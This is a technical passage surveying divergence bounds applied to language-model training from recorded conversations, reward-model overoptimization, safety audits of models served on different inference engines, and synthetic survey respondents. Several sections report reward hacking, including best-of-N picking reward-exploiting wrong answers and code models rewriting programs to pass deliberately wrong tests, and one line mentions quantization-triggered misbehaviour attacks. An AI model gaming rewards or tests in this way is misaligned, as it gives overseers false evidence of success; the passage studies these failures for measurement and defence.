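Work on language models still starts from this bound, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restate. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to training in which the model gives one answer per prompt and a checker grades it, and notes that the bound holds with KL in either direction. The penalty is unnecessary in that setting because, if the whole answer counts as one action, it doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so d_P equals d_Q and L is exactly the improvement. A KL limit is still useful because L has to be estimated from a finite sample of the old model's answers,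 and the estimate becomes noisy when the likelihood ratios are large.

### Learning from recorded conversations

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) uses these tools to justify a way of training models to write code over several turns with less computation. The model writes a program, sees one failing test, and revises. The reward at each turn is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. Ordinary training generates complete new conversations after every update. COBALT instead records conversations from a reference model Q once, cuts them off at each turn, and trains a model P to write only the next program. In use, P will create its own conversations instead of continuing Q's.

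The theorem covers policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most η in every state. With T turns, training on recorded conversations lowers average reward by at most 2√2·(T + 1)·√η compared with the best policy for real conversations. The proof uses the performance difference lemma and then Pinsker's inequality to bound how far each objective (recorded and real) can move from its value for the reference model, and adds the two bounds.

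A more direct comparison gives a much smaller number. For any one policy, the two objectives differ only in the conversations leading up to each turn, and every conversation starts from the same problem. If the TV per turn is at most δ, the conversations before turn k differ by at most (k − 1)δ. The average over T turns is at most (T − 1)δ/2, and choosing a policy by the wrong objective doubles it, so the cost is at most

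$$(T-1)\,\delta\ \le\ (T-1)\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

With a single turn this is zero, as it should be, whereas the published bound is 5.7√η.

In Chen and colleagues' four training runs, the KL loss stayed below 0.0005. At that value, the published bound for three turns is 0.25 and the direct bound is 0.03. But the theorem uses the largest KL over all states, computed for the whole program, while training software usually reports an average per token (a word or part of a word). KL adds up along a sequence, so at 0.0005 per token, a 6,000-token answer could have a KL of 3, which would make both bounds vacuous.

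The paper's results suggest that the KL per answer was well above 0.0005. On 572 recorded conversations, the reference model's next programs passed 12.9% of hidden tests and the trained model's passed 25.1%. The average pass rate can move by 0.12 only if TV is at least 0.12, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a KL of at least 0.03. The comparison is imperfect because the paper used a filtered set of conversations. At η = 0.03, the published bound is 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the direct bound is 0.24.

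The method raised the share of problems solved on the benchmark LiveCodeBench from 22.7% to 31.7% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 38.5% for another. The bound shows what could go wrong if a model moves so far from the reference that it faces conversations it never trained on, but it doesn't explain the gains.

### Rewards without a ceiling

The reward models in RLHF often give scores with no upper limit. R is then infinite and the TV bound is lost, because moving a tiny probability to an answer with a huge reward can change the average by any amount. A KL bound can survive. For any t > 0,

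$$E_P[f]\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\log E_Q[e^{tf}]}{t}$$

This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula for KL, and is useful whenever the average of e^(tf) under the source is finite for some t. Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, show that the logarithm in this expression, computed for f minus its source average, determines the best possible bound of this kind. If it is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, f is called sub-Gaussian, and the best choice of t gives

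$$|E_P[f]-E_Q[f]|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

A bounded outcome is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which turns this into R times Pinsker's bound.

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, the average can rise by at most 1.67 when the KL is 1.40. Best-of-10 sampling has that KL and raises the average by 1.54, close to the limit.

The gain in average reward per unit of KL depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Let S(x) be the share of the original model's answers with a reward above x. Moving a small probability p to those answers adds at most p·log(1/S(x)) to the KL and raises the average reward by roughly p·x. The gain per unit of KL is therefore at least about x/log(1/S(x)). For a normal distribution, this ratio is about 2/x, which shrinks as x grows. For an exponential distribution with average 1, it stays at 1. For a power law such as S(x) = x^(−3), it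 is x/(3 log x), which grows without limit.

The table shows this calculation for the power law, where rewards start at 1 and average 1.5. In each row, P is the original distribution with probability p = 1/√x moved to rewards above x, in their original proportions.

| x | Probability moved, p | TV | KL | Rise in the average | Largest rise at the same KL for normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
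| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 150 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.09 |

The average grows without limit while TV and KL both go to zero. This distribution has finite variance, so finite variance isn't enough for the KL bound to hold.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. They then write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can earn a very high reward while its true value stays at the original model's level.

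With light tails, the average reward stays finite for any fixed KL and approaches its source value as the KL goes to zero. A fixed penalty on the KL protects less than a fixed limit on it. If rewards are exponential with average 1, raising the average to m requires a KL of m − 1 − log m, so the reward minus β times the KL grows without limit as m grows, for any β up to 1. Kwa and colleagues count exponential tails as light, and their theorem that true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens assumes that a best policy exists, but none exists in this example when β is at most 1.

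Kulynych and Asoodeh extend their estimates to unbounded functions by clipping. They cap f at a level M, bound the clipped version, and add the average amount by which f exceeds M under each distribution. For a sub-Gaussian f, this excess shrinks very quickly as M grows. In the power-law example, nearly all of the rise comes from this excess under the target, so data from the source cannot bound it.

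The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* discusses other remedies, including a cap on every answer's likelihood ratio. With a cap of B, the target average can't exceed the average of the top 1/B share of the source, which is finite whenever the source average is. Best-of-N sampling automatically caps the ratio at N. In the power-law example, a cap of 10 limits the average to 3.23, and best-of-10 raises it from 1.5 to 2.95, although a KL budget of the same size would allow any average. The post also mentions a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to limit the change in which states a policy visits, instead of the change in its actions. Kwa and colleagues answer that KL has the same weakness when applied to visited states.

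### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. One, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the scores looked approximately normal. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the upper tail again looked light. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling can miss very rare answers, so they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would have a KL of 13.35 and gain about 0.026 in average reward. (The printed formula uses a baseline reward of 0.33, but the reported gain fits −0.33.) With the same KL, a policy could instead give only the best 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary answers,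 which would raise the average reward far more.

This is decent evidence that those two models weren't exploitable in this particular way. We can infer little from it about larger reward models or training methods that search harder, and no search covers more than a tiny part of the possible sequences. Every reward model that scores texts of limited length has a highest score, since there are only finitely many such texts. The TV bound therefore applies in principle, but R is unknown and may be far too large for the bound to be useful.

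A developer can also bound the reward by design, which prevents the problem for the reward itself, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops falling once losses reach some level has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

### A bounded score and a bounded outcome

Suppose the reward model's score and the true outcome both lie between 0 and 1. Every limit in this section that holds for functions between 0 and 1 then applies to each of them. None implies that they move together. Take a model with three kinds of answer:

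| Kind of answer | Share of the original model's answers | Score | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but exploits a flaw in the reward model | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns an exploiting answer if any of the N answers is one, and a plain wrong answer only if all N are plain wrong.

| N | Average score | Accuracy | Accuracy that the exact limits allow |
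|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.34 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.03 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The score keeps rising with N, but accuracy peaks at N = 3 and then falls sharply. Rowan and Khisti describe how best-of-N sampling becomes more prone to reward hacking (earning a high score through errors in the reward) as N grows. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in RLHF, where further training lowered the true reward once the model passed a certain KL divergence from the original.

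For training with a KL penalty, a formula shows when the two separate. As t = 1/β grows, the average of any outcome f changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}E_P[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_P(f,r)$$

which is the covariance between the outcome and the reward under the current policy. At the start, the developer can estimate it from the original model's answers. Later it may change sign, because training has removed the answers that kept it positive. In the example, score and correctness go together among the original model's answers, but once the plain wrong answers have nearly gone, the highest scores belong to the exploiting ones.

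Light-tailed errors don't prevent this either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value keeps rising with the reward if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and they think a lack of independence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline. They also show that true value can stop rising even if errors average zero at every level of true value. In their example, true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors. Selecting ever higher rewards then favours these mediocre answers. They say the average true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers, but true value still stops rising.

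COBALT's experiments show the same separation in code. In preliminary runs, rewarding models in proportion to the share of tests passed taught them to keep writing partly correct programs, so Chen and colleagues reserved most of the reward for programs that pass every test. They then swapped expected outputs in some of the visible tests for 184 problems and counted the turns in which a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test. For one model, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 after, and the share of problems solved fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight turns of revision. Adding corrupted feedback to the training data cut the count to 85 but slightly lowered the model's results on LiveCodeBench.

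## An audited language model on different serving software

Developers often test a language model's safety on research software, then serve it to users on an inference engine, which is built to answer many requests quickly. Even with identical weights, differences in hardware, numerical precision and the grouping of requests into batches slightly change the probability of each next token, so the model people use differs slightly from the one tested. Kulynych and Asoodeh use the integral probability boundary (IPB), the curve from the classifier section, to bound how far a test score could have moved, without scoring any answers from the new engine.

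A sample from the source Q is a request chosen at random from a test set and an answer sampled from the model running on the original software. A sample from the target P is the same, except that the model runs on the new software. The outcome f is any score between 0 and 1 for a request and its answer, such as 1 if the model complied with a harmful request and 0 if it refused.

### Estimating the curve from sampled answers

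Nobody can list every possible answer, but the software can compute the probability of any given one. That is enough to estimate the curve:

1. Sample n answers from the source.
2. Compute each answer's likelihood ratio L, its probability on the new engine divided by its probability on the original software.
3. Sort the answers from the highest ratio to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, adding 1/n to the source average and L/n to the target average for each answer, and plot a point after each one.
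5. Divide every target average by the final total, so that the curve ends at 1, and join the points with straight lines.

This is the filling procedure with each sampled answer as its own group. For example, suppose a sample of ten people from the classifier's three groups has seven from A, two from B and one from C. The sorted ratios are 4, 1, 1 and then 4/7 seven times. The points include (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (1, 1), which are the corners of the exact curve.

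The ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so in practice one computes its log by adding up the tokens' differences in log probability. The probability of drawing the request is the same under P and Q, so it cancels.

### Three served versions of one model

Kulynych and Asoodeh compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct running on the Hugging Face transformers library with three versions running on the inference engine vLLM. The original ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and wrote answers of up to 512 tokens. The vLLM versions were the plain model, one compressed to 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and one compressed to 4-bit integers (INT4). Each vLLM version processed the original's answers once to compute their probabilities.

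The requests were harmful prompts, 200 from HarmBench, 200 from StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each request and answer and returned 1 for meaningful compliance or 0 for refusal. To check the bounds, Kulynych and Asoodeh also measured compliance on the served versions.

The bounds for plain vLLM were fairly narrow, within 5 percentage points of the original compliance rate on StrongREJECT. They were loose for the compressed versions, though the INT4 version's compliance on HarmBench almost reached the lower limit. All the observed compliance rates were below 20%, so no lower limit could be far below them in percentage points. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model needs a new audit.

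The five points are about the size of the audit's sampling error. With 200 requests and a compliance rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points.

As a baseline, they estimated the KL divergence from the same ratios and applied Pinsker's inequality or the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, whichever gave the tighter bound. They conclude that the curve estimates the scores accurately and the KL bounds do not. Pinsker's inequality gives a margin of 5 points only if the KL divergence over the whole answer is at most 0.005, which is about 0.00001 per token for a 512-token answer.

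An auditor who kept each answer's score can improve on either bound by estimating the average score on the new engine directly. The estimate is the average of each score multiplied by its answer's likelihood ratio. If 10 of 200 answers complied and their average ratio is 1.2, the estimated compliance rate is 6%. The curve is more useful to someone who has only the published average, or who wants one limit for many metrics.

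### Compression and refusals

Loose bounds are reasonable for compressed models because the effects of compression vary widely. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that audits have found both increases and decreases in refusal, depending on the model and method. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that INT4 compression raised both compliance on a refusal benchmark and the rate of deception. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a compressed model's safety directly rather than approve it on general quality alone.

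*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the intermediate results a model stores while generating text, rather than its weights. Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.1% of 520 harmful prompts without compression, 94.4% at 4 bits and 40.6% at 2 bits. Mistral-7B's refusal rate barely changed at 4 bits, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because the model complied with 15.2% of the prompts it had previously refused but began refusing nearly as many others.

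Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons of benchmark accuracy. The share of items on which a model went from right to wrong or wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. A bound that holds for every possible metric has to allow for all the changes going the same way, so it will usually be much wider than the actual change.

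Testing the served model directly also takes many test items. Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 1,855 items to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within 2 points of the original's, even if there is no true difference and both models answer the same items. The 100 to 200 requests in each safety test would be far too few for that precision.

### Why the likelihood ratio needs a limit

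Suppose no answer is more than B times as likely on the new engine as on the original software. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated curve ĝ is close to the true curve g everywhere:

$$\sup_\alpha|\hat g(\alpha)-g(\alpha)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

With 200 answers and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.19B. Since B is at least 1, the theorem can't guarantee a margin of 5 points from a sample that small. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 295,000 answers when B = 2. Long answers make B much larger because the token ratios multiply. If every token can be 1% more likely, an answer of 512 tokens can be 163 times as likely, and the same guarantee takes about 2 billion answers. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst case, but that can't be established from the sample alone.

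A new engine could also make some harmful answers common even though the original software almost never gave them. Suppose the original model complies with 0.1% of requests and the served model with 50%, and the relative probabilities of different refusals stay the same. There is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 original answers contains only refusals, each with a ratio of 0.5. Step 5 then divides by a total of 0.5, and the estimated curve is the diagonal, which wrongly indicates no change. The total before the division should be close to 1, so a much lower total is a warning that the sample missed answers that are more likely on the new engine.

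Someone could cause this deliberately. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* describes attacks in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed.

No guarantee of this form exists without a limit on the ratio. One can cap the ratios at some B, but the error then includes the target probability above the cap, E_Q[max(L − B, 0)], and rare answers can account for most of it. In the experiment, Kulynych and Asoodeh capped the log ratio at 50 for numerical reasons. That allows ratios up to about 5 × 10²¹, which is too high for a useful guarantee.

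TV is easier to estimate. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by drawing half of the answers from each engine and averaging |p − q|/(p + q), where p and q are an answer's probabilities on the two engines. This quantity is always between 0 and 1, so about 18,000 answers are enough to estimate TV to within 0.01, however large the ratios between p and q are. The same sampling would work for the lines that trace the IPB, since 2·max(p − γq, 0)/(p + q) never exceeds 2. This sampling requires answers from the new engine, but still no judge.

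### How far apart two engines can be

Price and colleagues measured the TV between vLLM and another engine, SGLang, both running the same weights of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Answers were 500 tokens long, and the engines chose each token from the 20 most likely unless the table gives another number.

| Condition | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Request for a story | 0.586 |
| Same request, 5 most likely tokens | 0.86 |
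| Same request, 100 most likely tokens | 0.45 |
| Request for code | 0.37 |
| Story answers, rescored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Story answers, rescored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

The last two rows reuse the original answers, so they are not exactly TV distances between the engines under those conditions.

The differences per token were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in log probability for the story. If they were independent, the log ratio of a 500-token answer would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which corresponds to a TV of about 0.42. The rest comes from answers with a token that one engine allowed and the other excluded. These answers make up about half of the 0.586 and make the KL divergence infinite. Kulynych and Asoodeh avoided this problem by sampling from all tokens, but many services sample from only some of them.

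These distances look hard to reconcile with a margin of 5 points for plain vLLM, but the models and pairs of engines differ, and Price and colleagues forced every answer to run to 500 tokens. They also found smaller differences where the model was more confident of its next token. Refusals are often short and predictable, which may explain part of the gap.

They also found that the probabilities an engine uses to write a text can differ from those its scoring function gives for the finished text. SGLang's scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the answers SGLang had just written. For vLLM the figure was 0.6%. Kulynych and Asoodeh used vLLM's scoring function, so their ratios may differ slightly from those of the served model. Judging by the table, a curve computed for one batch size may not hold for another.

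### One failure in a million

Suppose an audit finds a failure rate of one in a million, and the TV between the original and served models is 0.01. The TV bound then allows a failure rate of 0.010001, just over 1%. On a service that answers 100 million requests a day, the audited rate gives 100 failures a day, while the bound allows about a million. If instead no answer became more than 1.1 times as likely, the failure rate is at most 1.1 in a million, or 110 failures a day.

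The reason is clear from an exact formula. If the original model could produce every failing answer, then

$$E_P[f]=E_Q[f]\times(\text{average likelihood ratio of the failing answers})$$

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A limit B on the ratio also limits this average, so the failure rate can grow at most B-fold, however rare failures are. TV limits only the total probability that moves, and all of it could move to failures, which would make them about 10,000 times as likely. A ratio limit of 1.1 is compatible with a TV of up to 0.09, nine times the TV in the example, yet it gives a bound about 9,000 times smaller.

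A ratio limit is much harder to establish because it has to hold for every possible answer, including those nobody has seen. A software fault can break it while barely changing TV. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an August 2025 fault on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens the model should rarely produce.

To show by sampling, with 95% confidence, that answers above the limit make up less than a millionth of the served model's output, one needs about 3 million answers with none above the limit. The same number of answers without a failure would show directly that the failure rate is below one in a million, so checking the ratios saves only the work of judging the answers.

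If the failure is easy to specify, better sampling may reduce that number. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. This was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling in their tests on safety-related tasks. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn that estimators for the rarest events can be biased or return zero.

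The other route is to prove a bound on numerical error. A language model gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If no score moves by more than Δ, each probability changes by a factor between e^(−2Δ) and e^(2Δ). *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) proves this for a softmax inside the model, and the same argument applies to any softmax. Over 512 tokens, the factor can reach e^(1024Δ), so keeping it within 1.1 requires Δ to be at most 0.00009. Rounding a score between 16 and 32 to bfloat16 can change it by 0.06, so this kind of proof isn't feasible for ordinary serving software.

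A weaker condition also bounds the failure rate while allowing a few answers to have very large ratios, as long as their total probability is tiny. If the hockey-stick divergence from the classifier section is 0.00001 at γ = 1.1, the failure rate is at most 0.00001 + 1.1 × 0.000001, or 11.1 in a million.

### Requests and metrics outside the audit

The requests cancel from the likelihood ratio only because P and Q draw them from the same test set. The bound therefore doesn't cover a change in what users ask. Real users may write in other languages, hold long conversations or find new ways around a refusal. As with the book and kitchenware reviews, a TV bound that includes this shift is vacuous. The sampling settings and answer length must also match those in use, since Kulynych and Asoodeh's ratios are for answers of up to 512 tokens with no restriction on the choice of token.

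The curve also needs a source average as input. If nobody measured how often the original model gives wrong drug doses, the TV still limits how much that rate changed, but the rate itself could be anything. An auditor who stored the original answers can measure the original rate later by scoring them for wrong doses, provided the test set included questions about doses.

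## Synthetic respondents in place of real people

Some researchers now ask a language model to answer as if it were a particular person, such as a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, and treat the replies as survey data. Others use generated records in place of a census, or generated visitors in place of an experiment's participants. In the survey example, the source Q is the distribution of synthetic people, the target P is the distribution of real people, and f is a person's answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

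### A million synthetic Koreans

In April 2026, NVIDIA released a dataset of 1,000,000 invented Korean adults, each with a sex, an age, a province and several written descriptions. Its documentation doesn't identify the official tables or dates behind these attributes. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, sorted the records into 204 cells (2 sexes, 6 age groups and 17 provinces) and compared each cell's share of the records with official statistics.

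The TV distance between the synthetic data and the April 2026 resident register was 0.0181. For any subgroup made of whole cells, such as women over 60 in Seoul, the synthetic and real shares therefore differ by at most 1.81 percentage points, which Song and Hong call the share-discrepancy bound. The difference equals the bound for the subgroup containing every overrepresented cell.

Turning this into a bound on survey answers requires assuming that the average answer in each cell is the same for synthetic and real people, which was not tested. If this holds, demographic differences can move the average answer by at most 0.0181, and usually by less. For example, people aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the synthetic data and 16.30% of the register. If 80% of them and 40% of everyone else support a pension reform, the synthetic estimate is too low by 0.4 × 1.13 = 0.45 percentage points.

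The distance depends heavily on which official population counts as the real one:

| Reference population | TV from the synthetic data | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.0083 | 14,000 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 17,000 |
| Resident register, October 2025 | 0.0125 | 6,100 |
| Resident register, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 2,900 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals | 0.0056 | 30,000 |
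| 2024 census, all residents | 0.0142 | 4,800 |
| 2025 census, Korean nationals | 0.0139 | 5,000 |
| 2025 census, all residents | 0.0149 | 4,300 |

The register includes Koreans living abroad and leaves out foreigners, while the full census does the reverse. The register's distribution also moved by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice its smallest distance from the synthetic data. A pollster who wants to represent the electorate in April 2026 needs the register for that month, even if another reference is closer to the synthetic data.

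The equivalent sample size is the size of a random sample whose 95% margin of error equals the TV bound. For a share near one half, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so n is about 0.96/TV². Song and Hong use the equivalent sample size to warn that the bias of the unadjusted data could exceed the sampling error in a study with more than about 2,900 respondents.

This conversion treats a margin of error, which applies to one subgroup fixed in advance, as comparable to TV, which applies to the worst subgroup. They calculate that a random sample of a million people would have an average TV of 0.0051 from the register. A random sample of 2,900 would then have a TV of about 0.095, and matching the synthetic data's 0.0181 would take about 80,000 people. The synthetic data's mix of sex, age and province is therefore better than "2,900" suggests, but neither 2,900 nor 80,000 measures the quality of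 the answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) instead bases its number on answers, choosing how many synthetic replies to use so that the resulting interval is reliable.

### When the people match and the answers don't

Weighting each cell by its real share divided by its synthetic share makes both TV and the bound zero. The estimate then depends entirely on the untested assumption.

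Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example in which this correction makes the result worse. Real people split evenly between two groups, in which 30% and 70% answer yes, so the average is 50%. The synthetic population splits 70 to 30, and its groups answer yes 40% and 80% of the time, so the average is 52%. The wrong mix lowers the estimate by 8 points, which offsets most of the 10 points added by the wrong answers. Correcting the mix reduces the TV between the group mixes from 0.2 to 0 but increases the error from 2 points to 10.

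Generating more answers doesn't remove this error either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the model's average answer. If 45% of real people say yes and the model answers yes 50% of the time, a standard 95% interval contains the true share in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 synthetic answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives evidence against equal answers within cells. The study built a synthetic respondent for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, using their country, nine facts about their life and 21 statements about their values. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 attitude questions as these respondents. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real answers and, measured on the same scale, 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the synthetic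 answers. When GPT-5-mini answered the same question again, its answers showed only 12% of the variation that real people show beyond what their attributes predict.

A bound on the average answer can still hold when answers vary too little within a cell, because it only needs the averages to match. But Suchecki and Florès also found that the models exaggerated some differences between profiles, understated others and shifted answers by an amount specific to each model. All three errors can change a cell's average. The profiles in their study contain far more detail than sex, age and province, so the size of the problem in the Korean data is unknown.

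Synthetic respondents can match real people on each question separately and still give wrong conclusions about several answers at once. Suppose half of real people say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both, while synthetic people answer each question by an independent coin toss. TV is 0 for each question but 0.5 for the pair, and the share answering yes to both is 50% among real people and 25% among synthetic ones. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that synthetic populations from the language models it tested have this problem and don't reproduce how real respondents are distributed across combinations of answers.

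### A/B tests without visitors

An A/B test randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a web page and compares the results. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ask when a language model can replace the visitors. The model predicts an outcome y* for a visitor with characteristics x. A calibration function μ(x, y*), fitted to an earlier experiment on people, converts the prediction into an average human outcome, so the model's answers don't have to match human ones. Researchers then apply μ to new predictions and compare the two versions.

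Here the source Q_w is the distribution of the pair (x, y*) in arm w of the human experiment, and the target P_w is its distribution in arm w of the artificial one, where w is 0 or 1. If human outcomes lie between −B and B, so does μ, and its range is 2B. By the basic inequality, the average of μ in arm w changes by at most 2B·TV_w. The treatment effect Δ is the difference between the two arms, so the changes add up at worst:

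$$|\Delta_P-\Delta_Q|\le 2B\,(\mathrm{TV}_0+\mathrm{TV}_1)$$

The bound is exact only if both arms reach the worst case of the basic inequality in opposite directions. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the range is 1, and half the bound is enough.

Persson and colleagues suggest estimating each TV distance from fitted densities, from density ratios, or with a classifier trained to distinguish the two samples. A weak classifier understates the distance, as with the book and kitchenware reviews.

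The sampling settings affect the distance because the pair includes the model's random noise. If both samples use the same visitors, model, prompt and settings, TV is zero. If a higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness) doubles the standard deviation of normally distributed predictions without changing their average, TV is 0.32. At temperature zero each visitor has one fixed prediction, so a model update that changes every prediction, even slightly, makes TV equal to 1.

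Averaging several predictions for each visitor improves the calibration but also makes any shift easier to detect. In a simulation with very noisy predictions and a true effect of 0.30, the estimate was 0.02 with one prediction per visitor and 0.28 with 200. If the mean prediction moves by half a standard deviation of the noise, TV is 0.20 for single predictions and 0.57 for averages of ten. A smaller TV can therefore come with a worse estimate.

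Persson and colleagues tested the method on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. In 417 of them, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the share of people who clicked by 0.00116. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions gave 39% of this effect, and the two best calibrations gave 62% and 68%. Persson and colleagues describe the remaining gap as closed because it is within sampling error, but the data are also compatible with a method that misses a third of the effect.

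They then calibrated on the earliest 80% of the tests and evaluated on the rest. The total variation distances were 0.828 and 0.821, so with B = 1 the bound is 3.30. This bound is vacuous because two effects on a rate between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 2. Using the correct range gives 1.65, which is also vacuous because one of the effects is close to zero, so the two can differ by at most about 1. The realised error was at most 0.00013.

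The bound is loose partly because click rates are tiny. If no headline's click rate could exceed 5%, the bound would be 0.08, still about 70 times the human effect. It is also loose because overall click rates changed over time, which affected both arms and cancelled in the comparison. The characteristics also included the calendar week of each test, which raises TV much as the date did in the commuter example.

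### Rare groups in a synthetic census

Kulynych and Asoodeh compared synthetic and real records from California's 2018 census data, using 12 yes/no features such as sex, disability, marital status and age bracket. A neural network trained on about 300,000 real records generated 75,763 synthetic ones. These synthetic records are the source Q, and a separate set of 75,763 real records is the target P. The outcome f is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, so its average is the group's share of the records.

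The test functions are decision trees of depth 3. Such a tree sorts people by up to three yes/no questions, with later questions depending on earlier answers, and assigns each person a 0 or a 1. One tree picks out people who are white, married and over 60. The IPM for this class is the largest gap between a group's real and synthetic shares, over all groups that a tree can define.

The boundary curve uses the lines from the classifier section, with trees in place of all functions between 0 and 1. For each slope λ, let h(λ) be the largest value, over all trees, of the real share minus λ times the synthetic share. Then

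$$\text{real share}\le h(\lambda)+\lambda\times\text{synthetic share}$$

A slope of 1 gives the IPM bound. To estimate h(λ) for each of ten slopes λ, Kulynych and Asoodeh trained a tree to tell real records from synthetic ones, with weight λ on the synthetic records. They then took the lowest line at each synthetic share and compared the bounds with the actual shares of 2,042 groups of at least ten records.

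For some groups the curve's bound was 15 percentage points tighter than the IPM bound, and for the smallest group the IPM bound was up to 500 times larger. The search for useful slopes stopped at λ = 2, where h was below one record in 75,763. A group with ten synthetic records can therefore have at most about 21 real ones, or 0.03% of the population. A bound 500 times larger would be about 14%, which fits the reported gain of 15 points.

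The IPM is uninformative for rare groups because it is the largest gap in share across all groups, and that gap has to come from a large group. A group with a share of 0.01% in one dataset and 0.03% in the other has a gap of only 0.02 percentage points, even though one share is three times the other. The IPM applies the large group's gap to every group, so a rare group's lower limit is below zero and its upper limit is many times the group's actual share.

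The curve is also weak on rare groups. Standard training chooses each question for its immediate benefit across all records, so it can miss a small group. A group with 30 real records and 10 synthetic ones would break the limit of 21, but 40 records out of 151,526 hardly affect the training. Kulynych and Asoodeh warn that underestimating the maximum can invalidate the bound. With 12 features, an analyst can avoid this by counting the records in each group, since there are only 2,048 ways to fix one, two or three answers.

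They also computed a curve with a proven 95% guarantee for a simpler class, weighted sums of the features. At both ends of the scale, this curve cut the margin from 0.079 to 0.039, but 3.9 percentage points is still far too wide for a group with a share of 0.01%.

The Korean data show the same advantage without any training. The cell weights in Song and Hong are likelihood ratios against the April 2026 register, and range from 0.874 to 1.235. If 1% of the synthetic people give some answer, and the share giving it within each cell is the same among real people, the overall real share is between 0.87% and 1.24%. The TV bound gives a range of 0 to 2.81%.

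### What would reveal a wrong assumption

| Study | What the distance compares | Assumption about outcomes given characteristics | What would reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Hong | Sex, age group and province | Each cell has the same average answer in both populations | Real people's answers to the same question, cell by cell |
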